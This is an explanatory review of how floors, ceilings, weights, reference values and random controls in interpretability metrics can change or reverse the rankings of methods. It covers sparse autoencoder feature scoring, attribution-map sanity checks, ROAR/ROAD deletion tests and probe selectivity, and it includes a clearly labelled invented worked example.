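# How normalization choices in interpretability metrics reverse comparisons between methods

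## How interpretability methods are scored, and how rescaling can reverse a ranking

Interpretability researchers try to find out which internal parts of a neural network respond to which inputs, and which parts produce a given output. They have many rival methods for this, which they compare by scores. They usually adjust a raw measurement, such as the accuracy of a written explanation, before comparing it. They may subtract a floor, divide by a range, give some items more weight than others, or leave some items out. All of these are normalization in the broad sense of any adjustment that turns a raw measurement into a comparable score. Some of these adjustments determine which method scores best, though many look routine, and researchers have argued over real cases since 2018. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists incompatible metrics as a reason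 methods are hard to compare.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which successive layers transform. These numbers are the model's activations. A neuron is one hidden unit of the network's layers, and its activation is one number in such a list. Neurons are the obvious thing to interpret because they are already part of the network, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent concepts overlap and few neurons correspond to only one concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without any overlap,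 if the directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons' axes.

Either way, the interesting directions are not the neurons, and something has to find them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give the basic form:

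$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_E$, adds a learned offset, and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The result, $h$, is much longer than $x$, and each entry is a feature, which many papers call a "latent". The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_D$, by the feature's activation and sums the results to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which has two terms. The reconstruction term is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The sparsity term is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and usually makes the reconstruction worse.

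Training could lower the penalty in this loss without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every entry of $h$ and lengthening the columns of $W_D$ to match. Two papers prevent this with different normalizations, both applied during training, before any score is computed. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) fixes the length of every feature's column at one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each feature's penalty by the length of its column.

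Researchers measure how sparse an SAE is by its L0, the average number of features active per token; lower means sparser. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest entries of $h$, which sets L0 directly. Each feature also has a firing frequency, the share of tokens on which it is active. Most features fire rarely, but several studies have found dense ones, which fire on more than 10 percent or even 50 percent of tokens, according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025).

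Dead features, at the other extreme, never or almost never fire on a large sample of text. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive over ten million tokens. They trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which roughly 2, 35 and 65 percent, respectively, were dead. Dictionary size includes dead features, so the largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features.

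The share of features counted as dead also depends on the text used, the length of the stretches it is split into, and the cut-off for being dead. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran SAEs with 131,000 features over ten million tokens of web text in stretches of 256 tokens. On average, 15 percent of the features never fired. The figure was 5 percent with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and 1 percent with 256-token stretches of text closer to the training data. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nearly every feature of one SAE fired at some point during a million tokens, but about three quarters fell below a stricter threshold for being near-dead.

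### Scoring an explanation

A dictionary with millions of entries is too large for people to read, so language models do it instead. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) introduced the procedure. GPT-4 was given text on which a neuron fired and wrote a short explanation. Using only this explanation, it then predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other passages. The autointerpretability score measures how well the predicted activations match the actual ones, here by correlation. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

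Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE features. The first five features of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, which gives some idea of the spread behind an average. (The 0.55 belongs to a feature for the letter W and words that begin with it.)

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less. In detection, a language model reads whole passages and uses the explanation to decide which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. When people rated 81 explanations by hand, fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with their ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the older per-token method and 0.59 for detection.

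Karvonen and colleagues use a version of detection with 14 passages per feature. Ten of these are random, two contain the feature's strongest activations, and two more come from the rest of its range. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the score for a feature $\ell$ as plain accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Score}(\ell) = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

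where $y_m$ records whether the feature fires on passage $m$ and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's guess. An average over sampled features gives the score of the SAE.

This number is easy to misread because the score a judge can get without using the explanation varies between tests. If the feature is rare enough to be absent from all ten random passages, a judge that answers "no" fourteen times is right ten times and scores 0.71. Paulo and colleagues scored features on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, where guessing gives 0.50. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, uses a test in which the judge must find one intruder among five items, where guessing gives 0.20. An accuracy of 0.60 is therefore well above guessing in the intruder test, slightly above it in Paulo and colleagues'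 test, and worse than always answering "no" in the 14-passage test.

### Removing parts

A well-explained feature may still play no role in what the model does. To test this, researchers replace the feature's activation with another number, called the reference value, and see how the output changes. A replacement is necessary because the next layer needs some number in that place.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the usual ways to remove part of a network. The simplest is to set the part's activation to zero, but there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a given part. Adding random noise to the model's input, like using zero, can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use. Replacing the part's activation with its average over some set of inputs, or with its activation on one other input,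 keeps the network closer to its normal states. However, these two methods remove less than they seem to, because they delete only what varies across the chosen inputs. If every sentence in the set has the same grammar, the part's information about that grammar remains.

For SAEs the most common test of this kind is loss recovered. The researcher replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. In the notation of Karvonen and colleagues,

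$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the prediction loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with zeros in place. A score of 1 means that the swap cost nothing, and 0 means that the reconstruction was no better than zeros. Both differences are normally negative, because lower loss is better, and the signs cancel.

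The same idea applies to circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that supposedly do a particular job. One much-studied job is completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is Mary. The researcher removes everything outside the circuit and checks whether the model still gives Mary a higher probability than John. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behavior.

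There is more than one way to turn this into a number. Miller and colleagues, following the original work on this circuit, divide the circuit's preference for the right name by the full model's preference and multiply by 100. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that covers circuits, first subtract the preference that remains when everything has been removed:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{p_{\text{circuit}} - p_{\text{empty}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{empty}}}$$

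Here $p$ measures the preference for one answer over another, first for the circuit and then for the full network. The value subtracted from each is the preference of the network with all its parts removed. For an imperfect circuit, the two formulas agree only if this emptied network has no preference. Both formulas are called faithfulness, and Mueller and colleagues remark that researchers often define the term ad hoc.

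### Three things called a baseline

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from using the word "baseline" for three different things. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) deals with methods that divide the credit for an output among the parts of an input. It uses "baseline" for whatever replaces a missing part, such as a constant, a blurred version, or random noise. A clearer name for this is a reference value. Other papers use the word for a rival technique, which is better called a comparison method. For example, Karvonen and colleagues compare SAEs with principal component analysis, an old statistical method for finding the main directions in data. The third meaning is a random control, in which the same method is run with something essential randomized to show what it scores without learned structure.

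A single paper can use "baseline" in more than one sense. Gao and colleagues use it for an older SAE design and, a few pages later, for the loss with activations set to zero. Cunningham and colleagues list four baselines for their SAE features, of which three are comparison methods and the fourth, a set of random directions, is a random control.

Random controls also differ in what they randomize. Shi and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The first is an SAE trained on a language model with random weights, which removes everything the language model learned. The second is an SAE trained on the real model with some of the SAE's parameters frozen at their random initial values, which removes only part of what the SAE learned because the other parameters still train. A high score for the first control suggests that the trained SAE's score may not depend on what the language model learned, and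 a high score for the second suggests that it may not depend on training the frozen parameters.

### When rescaling can change the order

Nearly all of these scores fit one pattern. Let $r_i$ be the raw result for item $i$, which may be a feature, a task or a sentence. Let $f_i$ be the floor, the result that should count as zero, and $c_i$ the ceiling, the result that should count as one. The normalized score of the item, and the score of a method over a population $P$ of items with weights $w_i$, are then

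$$s_i = \frac{r_i - f_i}{c_i - f_i}, \qquad S = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}$$

For loss recovered, the floor is the loss when the activations are replaced with zeros, and the ceiling is the unmodified model's loss. For plain accuracy, the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, even if nobody chose them explicitly.

Now take two methods, A and B, on one task, with the same floor $f$ and the same ceiling $c$ for both. Their difference is

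$$S_A - S_B = \frac{r_A - r_B}{c - f}$$

If the ceiling lies above the floor, this has the same sign as the raw difference, so no shared floor and ceiling can put B ahead of A. It can make the lead look very different. Raw scores of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.50 and 0.25 with a floor of 0.60, and A suddenly seems twice as good. (For a loss, the ceiling lies below the floor, and the division turns "lower is better" into "higher is better", again for both methods alike.)

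Switching the reference value from zero to the average cannot reverse the ranking of two SAEs by loss recovered if they are tested at the same place in the same model on the same text, because they share both limits. Comparing a score from a paper that used zero with one from a paper that used the average can mislead, and Shi and colleagues note that the two kinds of score are not comparable. In circuit evaluations, the reference value replaces everything outside the circuit, so changing it changes the raw result $p_{\text{circuit}}$ as well as the floor. The argument above therefore doesn't apply to circuits, even when they are tested on the same model and text.

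The argument also assumes that higher scores are better. Mueller and colleagues report one measure that rewards higher faithfulness and another that rewards closeness to 1, because a circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out parts that hurt its performance. At a given size, a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 ranks above one at 0.9 on the first measure but below it on the second. The argument assumes a single task as well. When scores are combined over several tasks, dividing by each task's range gives more weight to tasks with smaller ranges. A lead of 0.05 on a task with a range of 0.1 becomes 0.5, which outweighs a lead of 0.4 on a task with a range of 1, even though both methods face the same limits.

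Beyond these cases, a reversal requires something that differs between the methods, which may be the floor, the ceiling, the weights or the population. If each method's score is its raw score minus its own floor, B overtakes A when A's floor exceeds B's by more than A's raw lead. Separate ceilings can also reverse the order. Changing the weights or leaving items out can reverse it only if some of A's items score lower than some of B's, because a weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest item.

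*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) shows how much weights alone can change a score. The study trains SAEs on a model of patients' disease histories, describes each feature with a rule, and scores the rule by its correlation with the feature. On the same 7,167 features with the same rules, the median score was 0.725 when strong activations were weighted more heavily, 0.699 when those weights were divided by each feature's average activation, and 0.627 without activation weights. The first two versions ranked the features almost identically. But a separate check on 7,056 features found that for 16.5 percent of them, no candidate rule that scored highest under the first version still did under the second.

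### Two invented dictionaries

In this invented example, dictionaries A and B have 10,000 features each. In A, 6,000 features are dead and 4,000 are live. Of the live features, 3,600 fire rarely and have an autointerpretability score of 0.85, while 400 fire often and score 0.35. In B, 500 features are dead and 9,500 are live, and all the live ones score 0.70.

| What the score counts | A | B | Question it answers |
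|---|---|---|---|
| Live features, equally | 0.80 | 0.70 | How good is the explanation of a live feature picked at random? |
| All features, dead ones as zero | 0.32 | 0.665 | How much explained material does a dictionary of this size yield? |
| Live features, by number of firings | 0.40 | 0.70 | How good is the explanation of a feature that someone meets while reading the model's activity on text? |
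| Live features, minus a random control | 0.05 | 0.10 | How much of the score depends on learned structure? |

A wins the first row and B wins the other three, even though the underlying measurements of the trained features' explanations are the same throughout. The last row also uses the scores of each dictionary's random control, which are also invented: 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B.

The first row is the mean of A's live features, (3,600 × 0.85 + 400 × 0.35) / 4,000 = 0.80. Karvonen and colleagues sample only live features, so their autointerpretability score belongs in this row. This mean suits a researcher who wants to study individual features. It understates how useful A is to that researcher, because 3,600 of A's features have explanations that score above 0.80 and none of B's do.

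In the second row the totals stay the same but the divisor is 10,000, which gives 3,200 / 10,000 for A and 6,650 / 10,000 for B. Scoring dead features as zero is a choice. Because they have no activating text, there is no explanation to test, and their scores could instead be left blank. For A to match B, each dead feature would have to count for about 0.63, which would be hard to defend when measuring how much a dictionary of fixed size delivers. A's share of dead features, 60 percent, is close to the 65 percent in the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues.

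The third row shows the case where A's 400 frequent features account for 90 percent of its firings, so that each fires 81 times as often as a rare one. A's average becomes 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.40. B's average stays at 0.70 however often each feature fires, because all its live features score the same. B scores higher than A whenever the frequent features make up more than 30 percent of A's firings, so the reversal does not require a share as high as 90 percent.

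Some evidence suggests that frequent features score low. The Boltz-1 study found almost no clearly interpretable features in a high-frequency band. But when Gao and colleagues explained features by short patterns of tokens, very dense features were easy to explain, because a pattern that fires nearly everywhere is trivial to describe. In that case, weighting features by how often they fire would favor the dictionary with dense features.

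The fourth row subtracts each dictionary's own control score, which gives 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 for A and 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 for B. Judging by this control, most of A's high score is available without learned structure. The general formula also divides this excess by the distance from the control score to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, that gives 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20 for A and 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 for B, so B still leads. But if B's control had scored 0.64 instead of 0.60, B would lead by 0.06 to 0.05 before the division, and A would lead by 0.20 to about 0.17 after it.

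## Signs, blank pixels and random labels: the first disputes, 2018 to 2022

Researchers were arguing about normalization years before anyone scored the features of an SAE. The first disputes concerned attribution maps, which give every pixel of an image a score for its importance to a network's output. The simplest map is the gradient, where a pixel's score is the change in the output per small change in that pixel. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, also compares the image with a reference image:

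$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's score for one class, $x$ is the image and $x'$ is the reference image, which is usually black. The method fades the image in from the reference as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, averages the gradient at pixel $i$ along the way, and multiplies this average by the difference between the pixel's value and its reference value. The pixel scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. A negative score means the pixel lowered the class score relative to the reference. A pixel with the same value in both images scores zero, regardless of how the network uses it.

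Suppose a network computes $F = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5x_3$, the image is $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and the reference is black. The three pixels score 3, −1 and 0. The third pixel scores 0 because it is black in both images, even though the network is most sensitive to it.

### Maps from random networks

An attribution map that explains what a network has learned should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They randomized each network's weights layer by layer, from the top layer down to the first, and recomputed the maps after each step. They used 200 ImageNet photographs for Inception v3, an image classifier, and 200 handwritten digits from MNIST for two smaller networks. They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of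 each map by score and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the pixels are in the same order in both maps, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

They concluded that random networks produce maps "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, did not change at all. They conjectured that the maps mostly reflect low-level structure in the image, which a network's architecture captures even with random weights.

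Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied that two choices in the analysis had produced the similarity, at least for integrated gradients. First, Adebayo and colleagues had taken the absolute value of every score before ranking, so a pixel that counted strongly for a class looked the same as one that counted strongly against it. Second, they had ranked every pixel, including the black ones. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black reference image all those pixels score zero in both maps, regardless of the weights.

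Once the signs are gone, zero is the lowest possible score, so the black pixels tie for last place in both rankings. The two maps then agree that four fifths of the pixels rank below the rest, even if they agree on nothing else. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, tied pixels share their average rank, and the other scores are unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image is

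$$\rho = \frac{3p}{1 + p + p^2}$$

The expected correlation between two otherwise unrelated maps is 0 when they share no zeros, 0.86 when half the pixels are zero in both, and 0.98 when 80 percent are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation. Two random positive vectors with 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, had a correlation above 0.8 when half of their entries were zero in both.

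They then measured the correlation in three ways on 50 MNIST images while randomizing a small network. The last column below gives the correlation to expect if the two maps have only the image in common.

| Pixels ranked | Signs | Correlation after randomization | Expected from the image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Dropped | Nearly 1.0 | 0.98 or more |
| Non-black only | Dropped | About 0.4 | 0.42 |
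| All | Kept | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The middle figure stays above zero because the formula includes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, which with a black reference is the pixel's brightness. Once the output layer is randomized, the gradient is effectively random too, so each score is the pixel's brightness multiplied by a random number. Bright pixels therefore tend to get larger scores than dim ones in both maps. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by random vectors, the average correlation was 0.424 (99 percent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437), about where the curve for the randomized network levelled off.

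Keeping the signs brings the correlation to zero even with the black pixels included. The black pixels' zero values now fall in the middle of the ranking, and the bright pixels land above or below them at random, so neither the shared zeros nor the shared brightness raises the correlation.

All three results are therefore about as low as they could be. The original measure's minimum was so close to its maximum that it could hardly have registered a change in the maps.

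Sundararajan and Taly argued that the original evidence failed to show that attribution methods are untrustworthy, though they did not claim that the methods are trustworthy. They examined one dataset and one method, which they had helped to invent, but thought the same problems might affect others. They also argued that dropping the signs had distorted the pictures. When they drew positive and negative scores separately, parts of the digit 8 changed sign as the randomization progressed. They agreed that visualization needed more work, because people look at the maps rather than the numbers.

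### The answer in *Sanity Checks*

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) answered in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a longer paper that superseded the first and reported the rank correlation both with and without absolute values. It confirmed the reply's main result: with signs kept, the correlation drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. But Adebayo and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, because the outline of a bird was still visible in the ImageNet maps after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. Two measures of visual similarity, which compare local structure and the directions of edges, also showed the resemblance, and both were computed without absolute values. Shared zeros explain little of this resemblance, since photographs are rarely 80 percent black.

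Their explanation was the same multiplication that produces the floor of 0.42. They held an image fixed, replaced the gradient with random vectors, and found that the image's structure dominated the product, especially in images that are mostly zero. The two sides therefore agreed about the mechanism, but Sundararajan and Taly treated it as an artifact to remove from the measurement, while Adebayo and colleagues treated it as a weakness of the method, because an analyst who sees a digit-shaped map may take the shape as evidence about the network. The correlations show that the scores change, but a viewer could miss the change when looking at the pictures.

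The paper's second test used random labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of them, and compared the maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. Gradient maps changed substantially, as did maps from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The scores from integrated gradients changed sign, but the digit remained clearly visible. Over both tests, the paper judged that the gradient and GradCAM pass, while guided backpropagation and a hybrid of it with GradCAM fail. Integrated gradients fell in between because its scores changed more than the visual appearance of its maps.

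That verdict depended partly on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. A good map should highlight the object that determines the label and should look different from the map of a random network. The gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks, so the gradient no longer ranked ahead.

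### Deleting pixels and measuring again

Another way to judge a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how much accuracy the network loses. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed why the simple version of this test misleads. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average color cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

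Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images and trains a new network from scratch. A lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better map. They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 input variables, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell even when they deleted the 12 uninformative variables first, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they started deleting the informative variables.

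With 90 percent of the pixels deleted, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. When Hooker and colleagues squared each score before ranking the pixels, the methods did slightly better than random. Squaring gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, because both drop the signs. Dropping the signs made integrated gradients look better here, although it had made the method look insensitive on MNIST.

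The order of deletion matters too. Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, so higher accuracy is better. The table shows percent accuracy on Food 101, a set of food photographs, when 10 percent of the pixels are left. SmoothGrad averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, and its squared version squares each map before averaging. Both use integrated gradients here.

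| Ranking of pixels | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top 90% deleted (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.35 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.27 | 82.90 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 72.93 | 27.81 |

SmoothGrad comes first in one column and last in the other. The signs of the scores probably explain part of this. In a signed ranking, the bottom 10 percent are the pixels with the most negative scores, so deleting the top 90 percent leaves them in place. Hooker and colleagues suggest that these pixels may matter as much as the positive ones. They preferred the deletion test because the methods they compared scored much the same when they kept the top pixels.

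The fill-in value was the next suspect. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, pointed out that a constant fill leaves visible holes, whose shape can give away the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the deletion leaves a hole there, and the retrained network can read the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, and the good map gets a bad score. They express this with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

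$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

In this formula $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ the class, and $M$ the mask that records which pixels are gone. The left side determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the surviving pixel values. With a constant fill, a network can recover the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all the information the mask contains about the class. That information can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network given only the masks of one method reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for a network given the full images.

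Rong and colleagues instead filled each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors (1/6 for each adjacent pixel and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise, which makes the holes hard to detect. This changed the ranking of four versions of integrated gradients, listed here from best to worst:

| Deletion order | Constant fill | Neighbor fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Plain, VarGrad, squared SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad |
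| Least relevant first | SmoothGrad, plain, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad | SmoothGrad, plain, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad |

VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their average. In the first row, SmoothGrad moves from last to first although the maps, the images and the deletion order are the same. Across eight methods, the new fill raised the rank correlation between the two deletion orders from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. With the new fill, retraining also made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped retraining. The resulting method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), takes 33 seconds per method, while ROAR takes over an hour.

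Agreement between the two orders does not prove that the ranking is right. Rong and colleagues note that one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, in which case the orders should disagree. The new fill also did not always increase agreement. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, it slightly reduced agreement on Food-101, although the methods were close together on that dataset. From 2023, other researchers instead rescaled deletion scores to the range each model can reach.

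Both tests also give blurry maps better scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed attribution maps with a filter that used neither the network nor the image. Such a filter cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. In their smallest example, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the value of the first pixel. One map points to whichever pixel the network supposedly relies on. A filter that makes every map point to the first pixel destroys all information about the network, but it improves the ROAR score because deleting that pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

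In real images the advantage seems to come from deleting pixels in patches. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71 percent accuracy when a random half of the pixels had been deleted one by one, but only 28 percent when a single random rectangle of the same area had been deleted. Neither deletion uses knowledge of the network, so a method can beat a random control of scattered pixels just by producing compact patches. This casts some doubt on the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, the winners in ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues described as appearing to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend reporting how smooth the maps are.

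### Choosing a reference input

The fill in a deletion test and the reference image in integrated gradients both stand for missing information, and there is no general rule for how to represent it. Black may work for a photograph, but in a table where a category is coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3, zero is one of the categories. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* compared six kinds of reference for four attribution methods on five tabular datasets, and no reference was best in every case. Constants, samples of the training data, and blurred or noisy copies of the input did well. Uniform random values and the most distant example in the data often did not clearly beat a random control, although uniform values had done well in earlier work on images.

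Advice in 2026 is mostly about disclosure. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The common reference inputs they list are zeros, the average input, samples from the training data, and structured references such as a blurred image. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist to help studies state theirs.

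### Probes and the two layers of ELMo

A similar dispute arose over probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy is supposed to show that the activations carry the property, but a flexible probe may simply have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell. For their control task they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with such tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. They defined selectivity as

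$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly and scored 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on tagging and 92.8 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain in tagging accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it found more grammar in the activations.

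Ranking by selectivity also reverses the order of ELMo's two layers. These linear probe results include a random control, an untrained network that runs on ELMo's word embeddings.

| Activations | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points on accuracy, but the second leads by 5.4 on selectivity. The ranking reverses because selectivity subtracts a different floor from each layer's accuracy, and the first layer's floor is 6.0 points higher, ten times its lead in accuracy. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings, and that probes use it as a shortcut. They offer this as an alternative explanation and leave open which layer represents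 parts of speech better. The second layer also beats the untrained network by a wider margin on selectivity than on accuracy, where the two are nearly equal.

The reversal disappears if, after subtracting the control accuracy, we also divide by the distance from it to 100 percent. The first layer then scores 0.903 and the second 0.902, which is a tie. With the hidden-layer probe, however, the second layer stays ahead after the division, by about 0.75 to 0.63. The reversal also does not occur on every task. When Hewitt and Liang trained a simple probe to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, the first layer led on both accuracy (89.7 to 84.5) and selectivity (6.7 to 6.2).

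*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task. Its method, which extracts the property by prompting the model, scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. Each word always gets the same random tag, so activations that identify the word already contain much of the information the control task requires. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the activations as much as the probe.

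## How often a feature fires: scoring explanations of features and neurons from 2023

The ranking of ELMo's two layers reversed because each layer had a different baseline. In 2023, researchers began scoring written explanations of SAE features and neurons, which differ in how often they fire. SAE training penalizes activity, so a typical feature is silent on nearly every token, while many neurons are active much of the time. The mix of firing and non-firing text used to test the explanations can therefore favor either features or neurons.

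Suppose a feature fires on one token in 1,000 and a neuron on one in ten, and the test text is five random passages of 64 tokens. The neuron will fire on about 32 of the 320 tokens. If firings are independent, there is a 73 percent chance that the feature will not fire at all, in which case its correlation with any prediction is undefined, however good the explanation.

Features and neurons differ only in degree here. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* course notes point out that neurons also tend to activate rarely, so random text is a problem for scoring their explanations too.

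### Top passages and random passages

OpenAI's procedure scores an explanation by having a language model use it to simulate the neuron's activations, then correlating the simulated activations with the true ones over all the test tokens. The test text is normally either random-only, which is a handful of random passages, or top-and-random, which adds an equal number of passages on which the neuron fires most strongly, excluding those used to write the explanation.

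Random-only text is the more natural test, since it resembles the text a model usually processes, but a small sample may contain no strong firings. Top-and-random text guarantees some, but Bai and Ma (2024) explain in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* that it penalizes missed firings more than false ones and so tends to accept explanations that are too broad. If a feature fires only on the word "lawyer" and its explanation is "legal vocabulary", the top passages all contain "lawyer" and the random ones probably contain no legal vocabulary, so the mistake lowers the score only slightly.

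Cunningham and colleagues used both kinds of text to compare SAE features with other directions in Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and used its individual coordinates in place of neurons. They also tested directions found by principal component analysis and by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are far from a bell curve. Random directions served as a control. For each direction, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five top passages, and GPT-3.5 simulated the activations on five more top passages and five random ones, 640 tokens in all.

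On top-and-random text, the features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later layers. They were about level with ICA at layer 4 and barely ahead in the final layer. On random-only text, every method scored much lower, but the features still led, again most clearly in the early layers.

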